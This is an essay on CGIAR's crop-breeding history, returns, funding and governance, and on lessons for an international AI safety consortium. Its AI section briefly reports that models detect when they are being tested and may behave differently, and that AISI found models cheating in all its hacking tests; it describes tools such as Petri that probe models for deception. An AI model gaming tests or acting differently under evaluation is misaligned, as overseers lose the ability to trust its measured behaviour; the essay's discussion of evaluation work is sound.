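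*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates what would have happened to whole economies without the new varieties. It uses the dates on which high-yielding varieties of each crop first became available, which international centres largely determined and no individual farming country could choose. Simply comparing countries that adopted the varieties early with countries that didn't would not isolate the effect of the seed, because a well-run country might both adopt it sooner and grow faster for other reasons.

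Gollin and colleagues compared crops within each of 90 developing countries. In an invented example, a country's wheat yields rise by 50 percent after the new wheat arrives, while its lentil yields rise by 10 percent over the same years. Good weather and better roads would have helped both crops, so the researchers credit the new wheat with the difference. They then weighted these gains by what each country had grown before the Green Revolution. A country that grew mainly rice received an earlier and larger boost than one that grew mainly millet. The researchers tested whether countries with larger boosts also grew richer.

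"Two Blades of Grass", a 2021 paper on the Green Revolution, estimates that new varieties raised food crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have cut income per person in the developing world by 17 percent in 2010, with a total loss by then of about $83 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. These figures don't isolate CGIAR's contribution, because they include the work of national breeders and probably some of the effect of the extra fertiliser that farmers gave the new varieties. Douglas Gollin, who co-wrote the paper, had also served on the CGIAR panel that assesses the impact of its research.

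Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria took a third approach in a 2024 study, estimating how much land farmers had planted with crop technologies related to CGIAR's work and how much each hectare gained from them. According to CGIAR's *New report* (2024), their evidence came from surveys of farmers and experts, seed sales, and DNA samples from plants in the field. DNA is useful because farmers often don't know exactly which variety they are growing. By 2020 the technologies covered at least 221 million hectares in at least 92 countries, and over six decades they had produced benefits equivalent to $47 billion a year. Dividing that sum by CGIAR's current budget of about $1 billion would be a mistake, because the benefits come from decades of past research, much of it by national programmes.

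The three approaches have different weaknesses, but the estimated benefits far exceed the costs in all of them. The 10:1 ratio is the safest estimate for CGIAR's breeding as a whole, while the much higher ratios for wheat are for one of its best programmes.

### Where the system worked badly

The early Green Revolution largely bypassed sub-Saharan Africa. In the late 1990s, modern varieties covered only about 22 percent of the region's land under primary food crops, according to SPIA (2014), CGIAR's panel on impact assessment. One reason was that the centres had less earlier breeding work to build on for cassava, sorghum and millet. Scientists in rich countries had been improving wheat, rice and maize for decades, so IRRI and CIMMYT could start with excellent breeding lines from North America, Europe and Japan. Nobody had done comparable work on the other three crops, and as Gollin and colleagues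 show, their high-yielding varieties came later and raised yields less.

Africa's farms also differed more from one another. A single wheat variety could succeed across the irrigated plains of India and Pakistan, where conditions were fairly uniform. African farmers grew many crops on varied soils, mostly without irrigation and with unreliable rain.

The wheat system suited maize poorly. *Fifty Years of Change in Maize Research at CIMMYT* (2024) reports that varieties that had done well in one valley for centuries often failed in the next, and that people's tastes in grain colour and texture also differed. In a project that began in the Mexican highlands in 1967, CIMMYT and its partners found no improved variety that beat the ones local farmers had bred. CIMMYT still set up an international testing network for maize, but many national programmes lacked the means to run precise trials, and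 results from both hemispheres took two years to arrive. The network gave national breeders useful material but was an inefficient way to improve the crop.

Even a technically successful variety could fail if nobody wanted it. In 1963 scientists at Purdue University discovered a gene that gave maize 69 percent more lysine, a nutrient that people need to make protein. Many experts then thought lack of protein was the world's main nutritional problem, and the UN Development Programme funded work on high-lysine maize at CIMMYT. By 1975 most nutritionists considered lack of calories the bigger problem, but the work continued, and by 1984 the programme had spent about $64 million on it in 2020 dollars.

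CIMMYT's breeders made the grain look like ordinary maize so that people would accept it, so buyers couldn't tell the difference and had no reason to pay more. Farmers still got lower yields and more insect damage, and few planted it. CIMMYT closed the programme in the 1990s.

Useful varieties can also spread slowly. NERICA is a group of rice varieties bred for West Africa, and CGIAR once estimated that only one in seven of the farmers there who would have profited from it had adopted it.

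Results in Africa later improved. Krishna, Lantican and colleagues found that CGIAR-related maize varieties covered about 34 percent of the maize area in 18 African countries in 2015. Research on drought tolerance that CIMMYT began in the 1970s, long before Africa was its priority, helped make this possible. According to CIMMYT's *Agricultural research adds billions of dollars to economy*, improved maize seed raises yields in sub-Saharan Africa by an average of 39 percent, and the region now has 30 percent of the land under CGIAR crop technologies. Bean varieties from the Colombian centre, CIAT, reached five million households in eastern and southern Africa. But Africa waited decades longer than South Asia for gains on this scale, and many of its national programmes remain weak. A third of them spent less in 2015 than in 2000, after inflation.

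### Who gained from the Green Revolution, and what it cost the environment

Critics have long asked whether the Green Revolution helped poor farmers. When many farmers harvest more grain, its price falls. Suppose a farmer used to sell two tonnes at $200 a tonne, earning $400. If new seed raises her harvest to three tonnes while the price falls to $160, she earns $480 but has to pay for extra fertiliser. Her neighbour, who kept the old seed, still sells two tonnes and now earns $320.

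Fuglie and Echeverria accept that farmers who did not adopt the new technologies may have lost income, but argue that adopters generally gained because each tonne cost them less to grow, and that cheaper food helped everyone who had to buy it. Byerlee and Dubin cite estimates from a widely used economic model that, without the international centres, cereal prices would have been 18 to 21 percent higher in 2000 and 13 to 15 million more children would have been malnourished.

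Kholová, Urban and colleagues (2021), in *In pursuit of a better world*, are less satisfied with this reply, although most of them have worked with CGIAR and think it has been very successful. They point out that Asian governments helped raise farmers' incomes during the Green Revolution by providing credit, subsidising fertiliser, power and water, and supporting prices. Without such help, they think, raising yields and hoping that prices fall more slowly is a risky way to fight rural poverty. They would like CGIAR to consider more high-value crops, which could earn smallholders more than staples do. The economic studies do little to settle this disagreement, because most add up benefits without breaking them down by who received them.

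The environmental criticism is that the new varieties needed heavy fertiliser and often irrigation to reach their highest yields. Kholová and colleagues note that the new varieties yielded about the same as the old ones or slightly more with traditional farming methods, and that the new rice sometimes yielded less in poor conditions. Fertiliser has polluted rivers and groundwater in many places, and farmers in parts of northern India have pumped groundwater faster than rain can replace it.

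Defenders answer that higher yields saved land. Gollin and colleagues tested this and found that the Green Revolution tended to reduce the area farmed, which left more room for forest and grassland. Their finding is strong evidence against the claim that the new seed encouraged farmers to clear forests, but saving land doesn't solve the water shortage in districts where wells are running dry. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*, Fowler and Coffey add that the centres have since helped develop farming methods that protect soil and use less water.

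Another fear was that a few modern varieties would displace thousands of local ones and leave the whole crop vulnerable to the same disease. Byerlee and Dubin report that the average number of traditional varieties in the ancestry of developing countries' spring bread wheats rose from 24 in 1966 to about 60 in 1997. Genetic diversity among these wheats fell at first and began to recover in the early 1980s. These figures are reassuring about the wheat that breeders released, but they don't measure how many traditional varieties disappeared from farms.

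### Will AI developers adopt shared safety tools?

National programmes wanted CIMMYT's wheat because higher yields pleased both farmers and governments, and they could adapt it themselves in their own fields. A consortium for AI safety could not assume that its users would want its work or be able to adapt it.

Some safety methods would probably spread as easily as semi-dwarf wheat. A training method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it more useful, so developers want it anyway. Other methods cost money, delay a release or make a model refuse some harmless requests, and customers may never notice the benefit. These are more like high-lysine maize, and developers are unlikely to adopt many of them unless customers or governments insist.

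A developer also has to adapt the method to its own models. A consortium could test a method on open-weight models, but a company with a secret model would have to test it there itself. The leading companies have excellent engineers for this, but smaller developers and many governments have few, much like the national programmes that lacked the means to run good maize trials.

The best available test case is Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it for its own work and released it in spring 2024. Researchers use Inspect to give a model a series of tasks, score its answers, compare it with other models and keep a detailed record of what it did. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made tests.

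J.J. Allaire, who led the software's development, explained in *Case Study* (2024) that the institute released it to build trust, create a sense of shared ownership and make it easier for others to take part. Those reasons would have been familiar at CIMMYT. The licence lets anyone use and change the software, and outside programmers can write their own extensions.

Most of the users AISI names are organisations whose main work is testing AI. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure spaces for running AI agents. METR, which measures how well models can work on their own, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes improvements to it. Other government bodies have also adopted Inspect, and more than 240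 people have contributed to its main software. These organisations already wanted to test models, and Inspect saved them work, much as a good breeding line saved a national programme years of crossing.

AISI names no AI developer in its account of who uses Inspect, but developers do use tools built on it. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses one AI model to question another in simulated situations and a third to judge whether the answers show deception or other bad behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Petri runs on Inspect. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A public institute's software thus helped a company build a tool that the institute then adopted, just as national programmes sent their own rice lines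 back through the nurseries. The shared collection, Inspect Evals, also includes 11 of Google DeepMind's tests of how well a model can reason about its own situation, under the title *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*.

Petri is also an example of a shared tool that a developer can adapt without revealing secrets. Models often detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. An addition to Petri lets a developer run the test with the instructions and surrounding software the model has in real use. The developer can do this on its own computers, so outsiders need not see the instructions or software.

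In May 2026 Anthropic handed over Petri, its tool for testing AI models, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also develops Inspect, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company. CIMMYT had gained a similar reputation for independence by leaving the release of varieties to others. People will be suspicious of a company that tests its competitors' models with its own tool, and a public consortium could keep such tools independent from the start.

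The hardest part of the nursery system to copy is the return of data. National programmes had little reason to hide how a wheat line had performed, but an AI company may have strong reasons to hide a bad test result. Nothing in Inspect's licence requires users to report their results, so AISI relies on separate voluntary agreements to get them. In late 2025 it announced that a new partnership with Google DeepMind would include shared access to data. It also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

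Besides software, a testing team needs secure computers, ways to control costs and people who can interpret the results. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook that explains how it built all this, because other groups kept having to work it out from scratch. A playbook won't build the same friendships as six months of training in a Mexican wheat field, but it costs less and can reach far more people.

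Nobody has yet estimated the return on Inspect, and doing so would be much harder than it was for wheat. The number of contributors shows that people find the software useful, but a developer can run every test in the collection and release the model whatever the results. A study like the one by Gollin and colleagues would have to compare how models behaved before and after their developers adopted a shared method, with other models as a control. The tests would also need constant updating, because models learn to exploit them. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

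## Who pays for research that anyone may use

CGIAR's research has returned roughly ten dollars for every dollar spent, yet its centres have struggled for money since the late 1980s. A high return to the world doesn't give any one government a reason to pay, because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

### When a country gains by paying

Suppose a dollar of research produces R dollars of benefit worldwide, and one country receives a share s of that benefit. The country gets back s × R dollars for each dollar it spends. If it considers only its own interest, it pays when s × R is more than 1. If R is 10, a country with a 4 percent share gets back 40 cents and doesn't pay. A country with a 25 percent share gets back $2.50 and would pay even if nobody else did. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

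Even the large country would pay for too little research. It would fund the best projects first, so later ones would return less. It would stop once R had fallen to 4, because its quarter of the benefit would then be only $1 for each dollar spent, although the world would still gain from any project with R above 1. Small countries would then have even less reason to add anything, since a country with a 4 percent share would get back only 16 cents per dollar.

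Small countries can do better by agreeing to pay together. If three countries that each receive 4 percent of the benefit put in a dollar each, their three dollars produce $30 of benefit and each country gets back $1.20. If one left, the other two would get back only 80 cents each and would stop paying, so the country that left would lose the benefit too. In a group of ten such countries, each pays a dollar and gets back $4, for a gain of $3. The larger group produces far more benefit but is harder to hold together, because a country that left would still get $3.60 from the other nine's spending without paying anything.

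Nobody knows exactly how the benefits of CGIAR's research are divided among countries, but large countries benefit greatly. US officials say that nearly 60 percent of American wheat land benefits from varieties derived from CIMMYT's, according to Mexico News Daily's *US invests $40 million in Mexican agricultural research center*. The United States therefore had good reason to fund CGIAR, and it was a very dependable donor for decades before withdrawing most of its money in 2025.

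This arithmetic leaves out the delay between research and its benefits. Philip Pardey, one of the economists behind the 10:1 estimate, told the journalist Ted Alcorn that cuts made now will determine how productive farms are in the 2030s and 2040s (*For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts*, Pulitzer Center, 2026). A government can therefore save money now by cutting research and leave a later government to deal with the poorer harvests.

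Nobody has a reliable estimate of R for AI safety research. Suppose a $100 million programme lowers the chance of a $10 trillion accident by one in ten thousand. Its expected benefit is $1 billion, ten times its cost, so R is 10. If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, R is 0.1 and the money would be better spent elsewhere. No one can yet tell these two cases apart, and AI safety research has no equivalent of fifty years of harvest records.

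The shares are a little easier to guess. The United States and China have the largest economies and the leading AI developers, so either might gain enough from better safety methods to pay for them alone. But a large share doesn't give a government a reason to publish the research it funds, and a government that fears its rival may prefer to keep the results secret. Companies will also pay for research that makes their own products more reliable. A consortium's money would add most to work that helps everyone a little and no one very much, such as tests that any developer or government can run, because that work is the least likely to be funded otherwise.

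### How money reaches the centres

No treaty obliges anyone to pay for CGIAR. Its members decide each year what to give, and Byerlee and Dubin report that people doubted from the start whether such a loose arrangement could provide stable funding. The Government of Canada's public grant record, *CGIAR*, describes $8 million as part of Canada's long-term institutional support, but the agreement ran for less than five months, from November 2025 to March 2026. CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025) records that Switzerland committed $15.5 million at a council meeting in December 2025 for that same year. Norway's commitment at the meeting covered three years.

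Donors can pay CGIAR through a World Bank trust fund, which has three compartments called windows. Window 1 takes core funding, which CGIAR may spend on its own priorities. Window 2 donors choose one of the 13 research programmes, such as breeding or genebanks. Window 3 money goes to a named centre, often with further conditions. Donors also sign contracts directly with centres, and CGIAR calls this bilateral funding. Windows 1 and 2 together are called "pooled" funding, although only Window 1 is free of earmarks.

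Until the late 1980s, most of CGIAR's money came without conditions. Byerlee and Dubin report that the unrestricted share fell from over 80 percent in 1990 to about 45 percent in 2006. Donors increasingly wanted projects they could claim as their own, many of them aimed at quick results. Byerlee and Dubin also blame CGIAR itself, which had taken on so many members and tasks that it lost its focus. Agriculture's share of all development aid also dropped, from more than 20 percent in 1980 to 4 percent in 2005.

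The core share is probably much lower today. CGIAR charges 2 percent on Window 3 and bilateral money to help cover central costs, and expected this charge to bring in $9.7 million in 2026 (CGIAR 2025). That implies about $485 million in Window 3 and bilateral funding. In the same budget, CGIAR expected about $202 million in new pooled contributions, of which $104 million was core. Core funding would then be about 15 percent of the total. The older figures may define "unrestricted" somewhat differently, but the decline is clear.

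Donors have reasonable motives for earmarking. Mendes, CGIAR's finance director, co-chaired a working group on the decline of pooled funding, and its terms of reference acknowledge that pooling can limit donors' ability to focus on what interests them. Earmarking can also give a country a better return. A country that gets back 40 cents for each dollar it gives to CGIAR's work as a whole might have a 25 percent share in a project on a disease that threatens its own wheat. Even if that project's R is only 6, the country gets back $1.50 per dollar. Earmarking therefore brings in some money that donors would not otherwise give.

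Every project relies on services that no donor chooses to fund specifically, including management, audits and independent evaluation. In the 2026 budget, nearly $20 million of the $104 million in core funding goes to CGIAR's central organisation instead of its research programmes. That is about 19 percent, while Window 3 and bilateral money is charged only 2 percent. Donors who earmark are to some extent free riding on those who don't. Mendes (2025) warned in *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* that leaving the charge at 2 percent could use up all the core money.

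CGIAR has one rule to limit earmarking. Within Window 2, a donor can restrict its gift further, to one area of work inside a programme, but it must match each dollar restricted this way with another on looser conditions. The rule exempts genebanks and doesn't apply to Window 3 or bilateral money, where most of the earmarking happens.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

CGIAR's fundraising campaign aimed for $4 billion over 2025–27 and $2 billion a year by 2030, according to its *Windows 1 & 2 Budget for 2025* (2025). CGIAR budgeted $344.0 million of pooled resources for 2025, but by December it expected to have spent only $264.4 million. For 2026 it budgeted $221.1 million, 36 percent less than the original 2025 budget. It expected donors to earmark 46 percent of the new pooled money.

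Even the lower figure was partly a forecast. When the council approved the budget, only $30.6 million had arrived, in advance payments from the Netherlands and the Gates Foundation. Donors had pledged almost half of the total in currencies other than the dollar and had yet to confirm those pledges in writing. CGIAR keeps a reserve for years like this, mainly to pay the centres in the first months, before most gifts arrive. The reserve stood at $124 million at the start of 2024, and CGIAR expected it to fall to $37.5 million by the end of 2025.

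CGIAR kept funding for the genebanks at the previous year's $26.5 million. Its plan for the programmes shows that breeding took one of the largest cuts, 40 percent, and would have lost more if management had not set a floor at 60 percent of the previous year's funding.

By April 2026 the outlook had improved. Milach and Sundstrom put expected funding for the research programmes at $229.1 million, slightly more than in 2025. This figure should be compared with the $176.9 million that the December budget had assigned to research, since the $221.1 million also covered central costs. Nearly 90% of the increase was earmarked.

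| Millions of dollars | 2025 (revised plan) | 2026 (December budget) | 2026 (April outlook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research programmes | 219.6 | 176.9 | 229.1 |
| of which core | 93.6 | 84.5 | 90.2 |
| of which earmarked | 126.0 | 92.5 | 138.9 |
| Breeding | 36.0 | 21.6 | 35.3 |
| of which core | 15.2 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Genebanks | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

Breeding recovered nearly all its funding, but its core funding was 40 percent lower than in 2025. The recovery was also very uneven. Funding for training and other capacity building more than tripled from a small base, while the programme on sustainable farming remained 26 percent below its 2025 level. CGIAR had agreed not to move core money away from a programme that received an unexpected earmarked gift. This reassures donors that their gifts add to the work they chose, but it leaves managers less able to even out funding between programmes.

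The total was still well below the average for 2022–24. In CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026), the council's new chair, Renaud Seligmann of the World Bank, wrote that setting priorities requires flexible funding. Ismahane Elouafi, who directs CGIAR, told the same June meeting in her *EMD Update* (2026) that long-term funding was still the "most significant structural risk". She hoped to find money from climate funds, development banks and new philanthropies. According to CGIAR's budget, however, such donors take a long time to recruit and mostly pay for work outside the shared programmes.

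CIMMYT depended on American money much more than CGIAR as a whole did. In 2023 it received $135.1 million in grants, including $80.7 million from the United States, according to Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*. About half of the American money came from the Gates Foundation, a private donor, and $34.7 million came from USAID, the government aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. CIMMYT's director, Bram Govaerts, said the American withdrawal left a $60 million gap. Other donors also cut back, bringing the combined loss to about $80 million, or 40 percent of the centre's budget, according to Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026).

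A Mexican official said that China was the only country willing to replace the American money and that it wanted to move the centre closer to China, according to The Fence Post's *Mexican official pleads with US to fund Borlaug’s CIMMYT*. In November 2025 the US State Department promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. Francisco Bencosme, who had led USAID's China policy, told Alcorn, "This is not a food security funding stream," and warned that the money might not come again.

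In February 2026, CIMMYT (2026) announced a $40 million award from the US government, partly for tracking crop diseases. It is unclear whether this includes the earlier $32 million. *U.S. to Invest $40M in Agricultural Research Hub in Mexico* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that officials presented the award as a strategic investment, not as traditional foreign aid. This is the s × R argument in different words, although it seems to have been more persuasive once a rival was ready to pay.

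Only large donors gain enough from the research to pay for it alone, which suggests that a consortium should seek a few of them. But as CIMMYT's experience shows, a centre that gets 60 percent of its grants from one country can lose much of its staff after one election. Many small donors would be safer, but they have the strongest reason to let others pay.

### What decays first

Stem rust is a fungus that can destroy a wheat crop shortly before harvest. In the early 1950s a strain called 15B cost American and Canadian farmers about $3 billion in 2007 dollars. The US Department of Agriculture responded by organising the first international wheat nursery, in which seven countries tested more than a thousand lines a year for resistance. By the mid-1950s breeders had the disease under control. CIMMYT's later nurseries developed from this work.

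The resistance lasted for more than fifty years, but rust fungi keep evolving, and breeders have to keep finding new resistance genes before the old ones fail. About half of international wheat breeding goes into disease resistance. With stem rust apparently beaten, breeders turned to other diseases. Meanwhile, CIMMYT's wheat budget fell by half in real terms between 1980 and 2002, and the center sent out far fewer nurseries and trained fewer scientists. Then a strain known as Ug99, after Uganda and the year 1999, overcame resistance that much of the world's wheat relied on. When Byerlee and Dubin wrote in 2009, it was threatening harvests across the developing world.

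Byerlee and Dubin blame several factors for the neglect, including the fall in funding, so more money might not have prevented Ug99 from spreading. But the episode does show why upkeep is easy to cut. When it works, there is no epidemic, so donors have no visible result to take credit for. The damage from cuts also takes years to appear, so CIMMYT could skip a season of rust screening without any farmer noticing.

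Evaluation can also be cut. In the 2026 budget, CGIAR's independent evaluation service reduced its planned spending by 28 percent, partly by doing fewer studies of whether CGIAR's research had caused the benefits claimed for it. CGIAR needs such studies to persuade donors to come back.

Even current work on wheat diseases is organized as a fixed-term project. NAAAN's *Global Wheat Health Alliance launched to strengthen disease resistance in wheat* describes a new partnership that will test thousands of wheat lines in five countries and train at least 100 scientists. It will run for three years, but rust is expected to keep evolving after that.

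Tests of AI safety need more frequent upkeep than wheat. Good resistance to stem rust lasted half a century, but a test can become useless within a year. Its questions may end up in the training data for new models, or models may improve until they all pass. Models may also recognise the test or find a way to cheat, as AISI found in its tests of hacking ability. If each of the 200 or so tests in Inspect Evals needed a month of an engineer's time every year, upkeep would take about 17 full-time engineers. The month per test is only a guess. Grants to build new tests rarely cover such work.

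Neglect is also harder to notice in safety tests than in crops. A farmer can see rust in a wheat field, but an outdated safety test still produces a score, which may look reassuring. A government that sees a passing result has no simple way of knowing that the test stopped measuring anything useful two model generations ago. A consortium for AI safety would need core funding from the beginning to maintain its tests, because project donors will usually prefer to fund new tests rather than repair old ones.

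### How the genome project got its money

The Human Genome Project had steadier support, though it nearly failed to start. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the US Department of Energy, which mostly funded physics and engineering, proposed the project in the mid-1980s. Many biologists objected that it would take money from their own grants. As late as 1990, the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner urged colleagues across the country to protest against "a waste of national resources", and he and another critic testified against the project in the Senate.

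The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was at first reluctant to join the Human Genome Project. It agreed partly because Senator Pete Domenici had introduced a bill to put the Department of Energy in charge. Advisers told the NIH director that his agency should take over the project, and Congress gave both agencies start-up money for the 1988 fiscal year. Competition between two government agencies thus helped the project get funding ten years before Celera existed.

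Competition from Celera led funders to increase their budgets further. Soon after Venter announced the company in 1998, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its support for sequencing at the Sanger Centre. *Notes from a Revolution* says Celera substantially stimulated the federal effort and doubts that the project would have finished as early without the company.

Free riding was also less of a problem for the project because two American agencies, NIH and the Department of Energy, and one British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for most of it. Each knew that the work would slow down badly without its money. NIH and the Wellcome Trust were large funders of medical research, which the sequence would help directly, and the Department of Energy had long paid for research on how radiation damages genes. The fixed end date also helped. The original plan was to spend about $3 billion over 15 years,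 which a finance minister can agree to more easily than a wheat programme that will need money for as long as rust threatens the crop.

Some AI safety work could be funded in the same way. Building a secure laboratory for testing dangerous models has a set cost and a completion date, as does developing the first version of a shared toolkit. A few governments could pay for either without a treaty. Running the laboratory and updating the toolkit would still need permanent funding.

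Rivalry is a less promising source of funds for AI safety than it was for the genome project. The public laboratories responded to Celera by producing the same sequence and giving it away. A government that fears losing a race in AI is more likely to pay for a stronger model of its own than for safety tools its rival can also use. The American money for CIMMYT suggests that fear of a rival can sometimes help keep a shared institution going, but on the donor's terms and perhaps only for a year.

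### Steadier sources of money

An endowment can remove the annual uncertainty, because donors pay once and the fund invests the money and spends the income on research. Byerlee and Dubin recommended extending the model of the Crop Diversity Trust, which supports seed collections, to some of the costs of running nurseries. The trust was then close to its target of $150 million. The Crop Trust's *Donors and Funding Status 30 June 2026* (2026) shows that its endowment has received $302.3 million, more than half of it from Germany and the United States. Seed companies have given little. Syngenta, one of the largest, contributed $1 million, and the German breeder KWS contributed about $36,000.

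If the $302 million fund could safely spend 4 percent a year, it would provide about $12 million, less than half of what CGIAR's genebank programme receives. At the same rate, replacing the $104 million of core funding in CGIAR's 2026 budget would take a fund of $2.6 billion, and donors who hesitate over a yearly gift may well refuse to give 25 years' worth at once.

An AI consortium would also have to decide how quickly to spend its money. With $2.5 billion, it could spend $100 million a year indefinitely or $500 million a year for five years. An endowment suits seed storage well because the task is permanent and its costs are fairly predictable. If the next few years matter most for AI safety, putting most of the money in an endowment would be a mistake. An endowment seems better suited to paying a small permanent staff to maintain tests and records than to funding research that uses large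 amounts of compute.

Treaty dues would deal with free riding more directly. Each member would owe a fixed share, usually based on national income, as CERN's members do. A government would then know that when it paid, the others would pay too, as in the ten-country example. But dues bind only countries that join and stay. The United States, long the largest contributor to the World Health Organization, left it in January 2026. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, and governments may agree to it only if the dues are low.

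Some consortia ask their users to pay. The rice-breeding programme for Latin America became a fund that its members own, manage and finance. Byerlee and Dubin consider it a partial success, but warn that such a fund raises some of the same problems over sharing as private research, and may not work for crops that poor people grow mainly to eat. An AI consortium funded this way would probably serve banks and health services in rich countries quite well, but it would find it harder to pay for work on languages whose speakers have little money.

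A weaker form of the same idea is to give donors something outsiders can't have. Mendes's working group proposed that any funder whose contributions passed a certain threshold, or who pledged that much for at least three years, get a vote on CGIAR's council. This could make multi-year giving more attractive, though it ties influence to wealth.

Governments could instead put a levy on AI developers. Agriculture has precedents, such as in Australia, where grain growers pay about 1 percent of the value of their crop towards research and the government adds money. If AI companies earned $100 billion a year from their models, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million. The companies would benefit from shared tests, and they create the risks that make the tests necessary.

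The comparison with farmers is imperfect, because grain researchers don't decide whether a farmer's crop is safe to sell. A consortium funded by a levy would test the products of the companies that paid it. If its income rose and fell with their sales, it would also have less money after a safety scare or a stock market crash. Governments could reduce both problems by collecting the money themselves and promising a fixed budget, though a later government could break that promise.

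A levy on revenue would also miss developers that give their models away. Governments could reach these developers too by charging for the compute used in training, but only if most countries with large data centres took part. A country that refused would attract developers who wanted to avoid the charge, and could still use every test the others had paid for.

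## Who decides in an international consortium

CGIAR's founders divided power so that no single body could direct the research. Since the 1990s, donors have tried to bring its research centres under firmer control, with limited success. The designers of an AI consortium would have to decide, before they build anything, how much control they want.

### Independent centres, donors and advisers

CGIAR began in 1971 as little more than a regular meeting. Eleven donors listened to four centres describe their plans, and each donor chose which centres to fund. The donors made joint decisions, such as whether to admit another centre, by consensus. The chair, always a World Bank vice-president, judged when they had reached consensus. Each centre was a separate legal body with its own board, director and staff. A Technical Advisory Committee of independent scientists reviewed the centres' work and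 recommended priorities.

Alex McCalla argues in *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?* (2014) that this design attracted aid money for long-term research without letting aid officials choose the research or hire the scientists. McCalla, an agricultural economist, chaired the advisory committee from 1988 to 1994 and later chaired CIMMYT's board, so he took part in many of the disputes he describes. The Gates Foundation helped pay for his history and then chose not to publish it.

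Autonomy let the centres move quickly. A director could start a breeding programme without waiting for a dozen governments to agree, because most of the money came without conditions and donors accepted one full outside review every five years. Scientists had a permanent place to work, which suited research that takes longer than most aid projects. Selçuk Özgediz's *The CGIAR at 40* (2012), a history from CGIAR's own fund, partly credits this structure for CGIAR's success.

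The advisers had influence because of how the World Bank gave its money. If they thought a centre needed $10 million and the other donors offered $7 million, the Bank would try to supply the missing $3 million, so unfashionable work could survive if the scientists thought it important. In the mid-1990s the Bank stopped using part of its money this way because it felt it was propping up centres that others didn't want to support. McCalla believes this broke the link between scientific priorities and funding, and that CGIAR's programme became whatever 18 centres separately decided to do.

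The centres' independence also led them to duplicate work. By the mid-1980s, two centres were working on maize in Africa, three on rice, two on cassava and two on sweet potato, and they were competing for the same donors. Small national programmes in eastern and southern Africa complained that one centre after another wanted special attention for its own crop. CGIAR's chair proposed that the centres work through a regional African body. The centres were hostile to this, and a task force suggested a committee to help them cooperate.

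Deciding by consensus gave small groups of CGIAR donors a veto. In 1990 the advisers recommended a single centre for forestry and agroforestry (farming with trees). European donors wanted to keep forestry apart from agriculture, which they saw as the main cause of deforestation, while Canada wanted to protect an agroforestry centre it had helped create. CGIAR ended up with two centres, and the new money that European donors had promised for forestry never came. The donors also agreed to admit a vegetable research centre in Taiwan, but a quiet veto later kept it out because of its location.

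### Reforms that left the centres in place

In 1994 CGIAR's advisory committee drafted a plan whose options included merging the 18 centres into 10. CGIAR's new chair was about to ask donors for more money and feared that talk of closing centres would undermine him. The donors shelved the plan at his urging, and the committee shredded all but three copies. In 1999 donors rejected a proposal to turn CGIAR into a single corporation. Two of the centres, CIMMYT and IRRI, discussed a merger from 2003, but IRRI backed out after its board's membership changed.

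The next attempt went further. It resulted from an independent review that the World Bank required, held in 2007–08 while CGIAR was planning changes of its own. The reform was meant to give donors and centres a common programme and make someone answerable for the results. It separated the bodies that did the research from those that paid for it. The centres formed a Consortium in April 2010 to coordinate their work, according to Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021). Donors pooled money in a Fund to pay for large programmes involving several centres, under contracts specifying what they had to deliver.

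CGIAR's annual funding did rise after the reform, reaching about $1 billion in 2013, roughly double the 2008 level, though high food prices had also made governments more willing to pay. But all 15 centres kept their boards, and the reform added a Consortium board, a Fund council and about 15 research programmes on top of them. McCalla concluded that "Old structures never die, they are just added to." He also doubted that the Consortium could enforce its contracts, because the centres were legal bodies registered in different countries and had kept all their authority.

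In 2016 donors and centres replaced the Consortium and Fund council with a single System Organization, overseen by a council of funders and developing countries. The centres secured some protection in the agreed principles, which CGIAR (2026) reprints in its current framework. Under these principles, the central bodies are to avoid "overreach" and respect the legal duties of the centres' own boards. Two-thirds of the centres must agree to any change in the framework.

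One CGIAR, a plan donors endorsed in 2019, tried to bring the centres under common control while keeping them formally separate. CGIAR (2020) proposed a common board of eight to ten people who would also hold two-thirds of the votes on every centre's board. *‘One CGIAR’ with Two Tiers of Influence?* (Global Issues, 2020) objected that the plan did too little for farmers, researchers and governments in poorer countries, and called for a real change in who governed the system.

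The centres' boards signed a further agreement in February 2023 to clarify what they were joining. It called for an outside review of the new arrangements, and Morrow Sodali's *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023) led to new rules that took effect in October 2024. CGIAR's *Governance and Management* presents the agreement as a step towards a united organisation, but it also describes the present Integrated Partnership as a "federated group" of centres. The 2026 framework calls the centres independent and autonomous. These descriptions sound much closer to the 1971 design than to the 2020 plan.

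Decisions still need approval from several bodies. For the 2026 budget, management wrote a proposal, the board agreed to it and the council approved it. Two management groups then endorsed each programme's plan, the executive director approved it, and each centre received a letter with the amount it would get. This procedure covers only pooled money, which is less than a third of the total. According to Milach and Sundstrom, the scientists who lead parts of a programme answer to its director for that work but also keep their managers at the centre that employs them, so they may face conflicting demands.

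*The organizational challenge of international agricultural research* (Lynam, Byerlee and Moock, 2024) concludes that CGIAR's successive reforms only partly succeeded. Jackson (2021), a retired scientist who worked at two CGIAR centres, complains that the organization has spent 30 years "navel gazing" and wonders what all the meetings cost.

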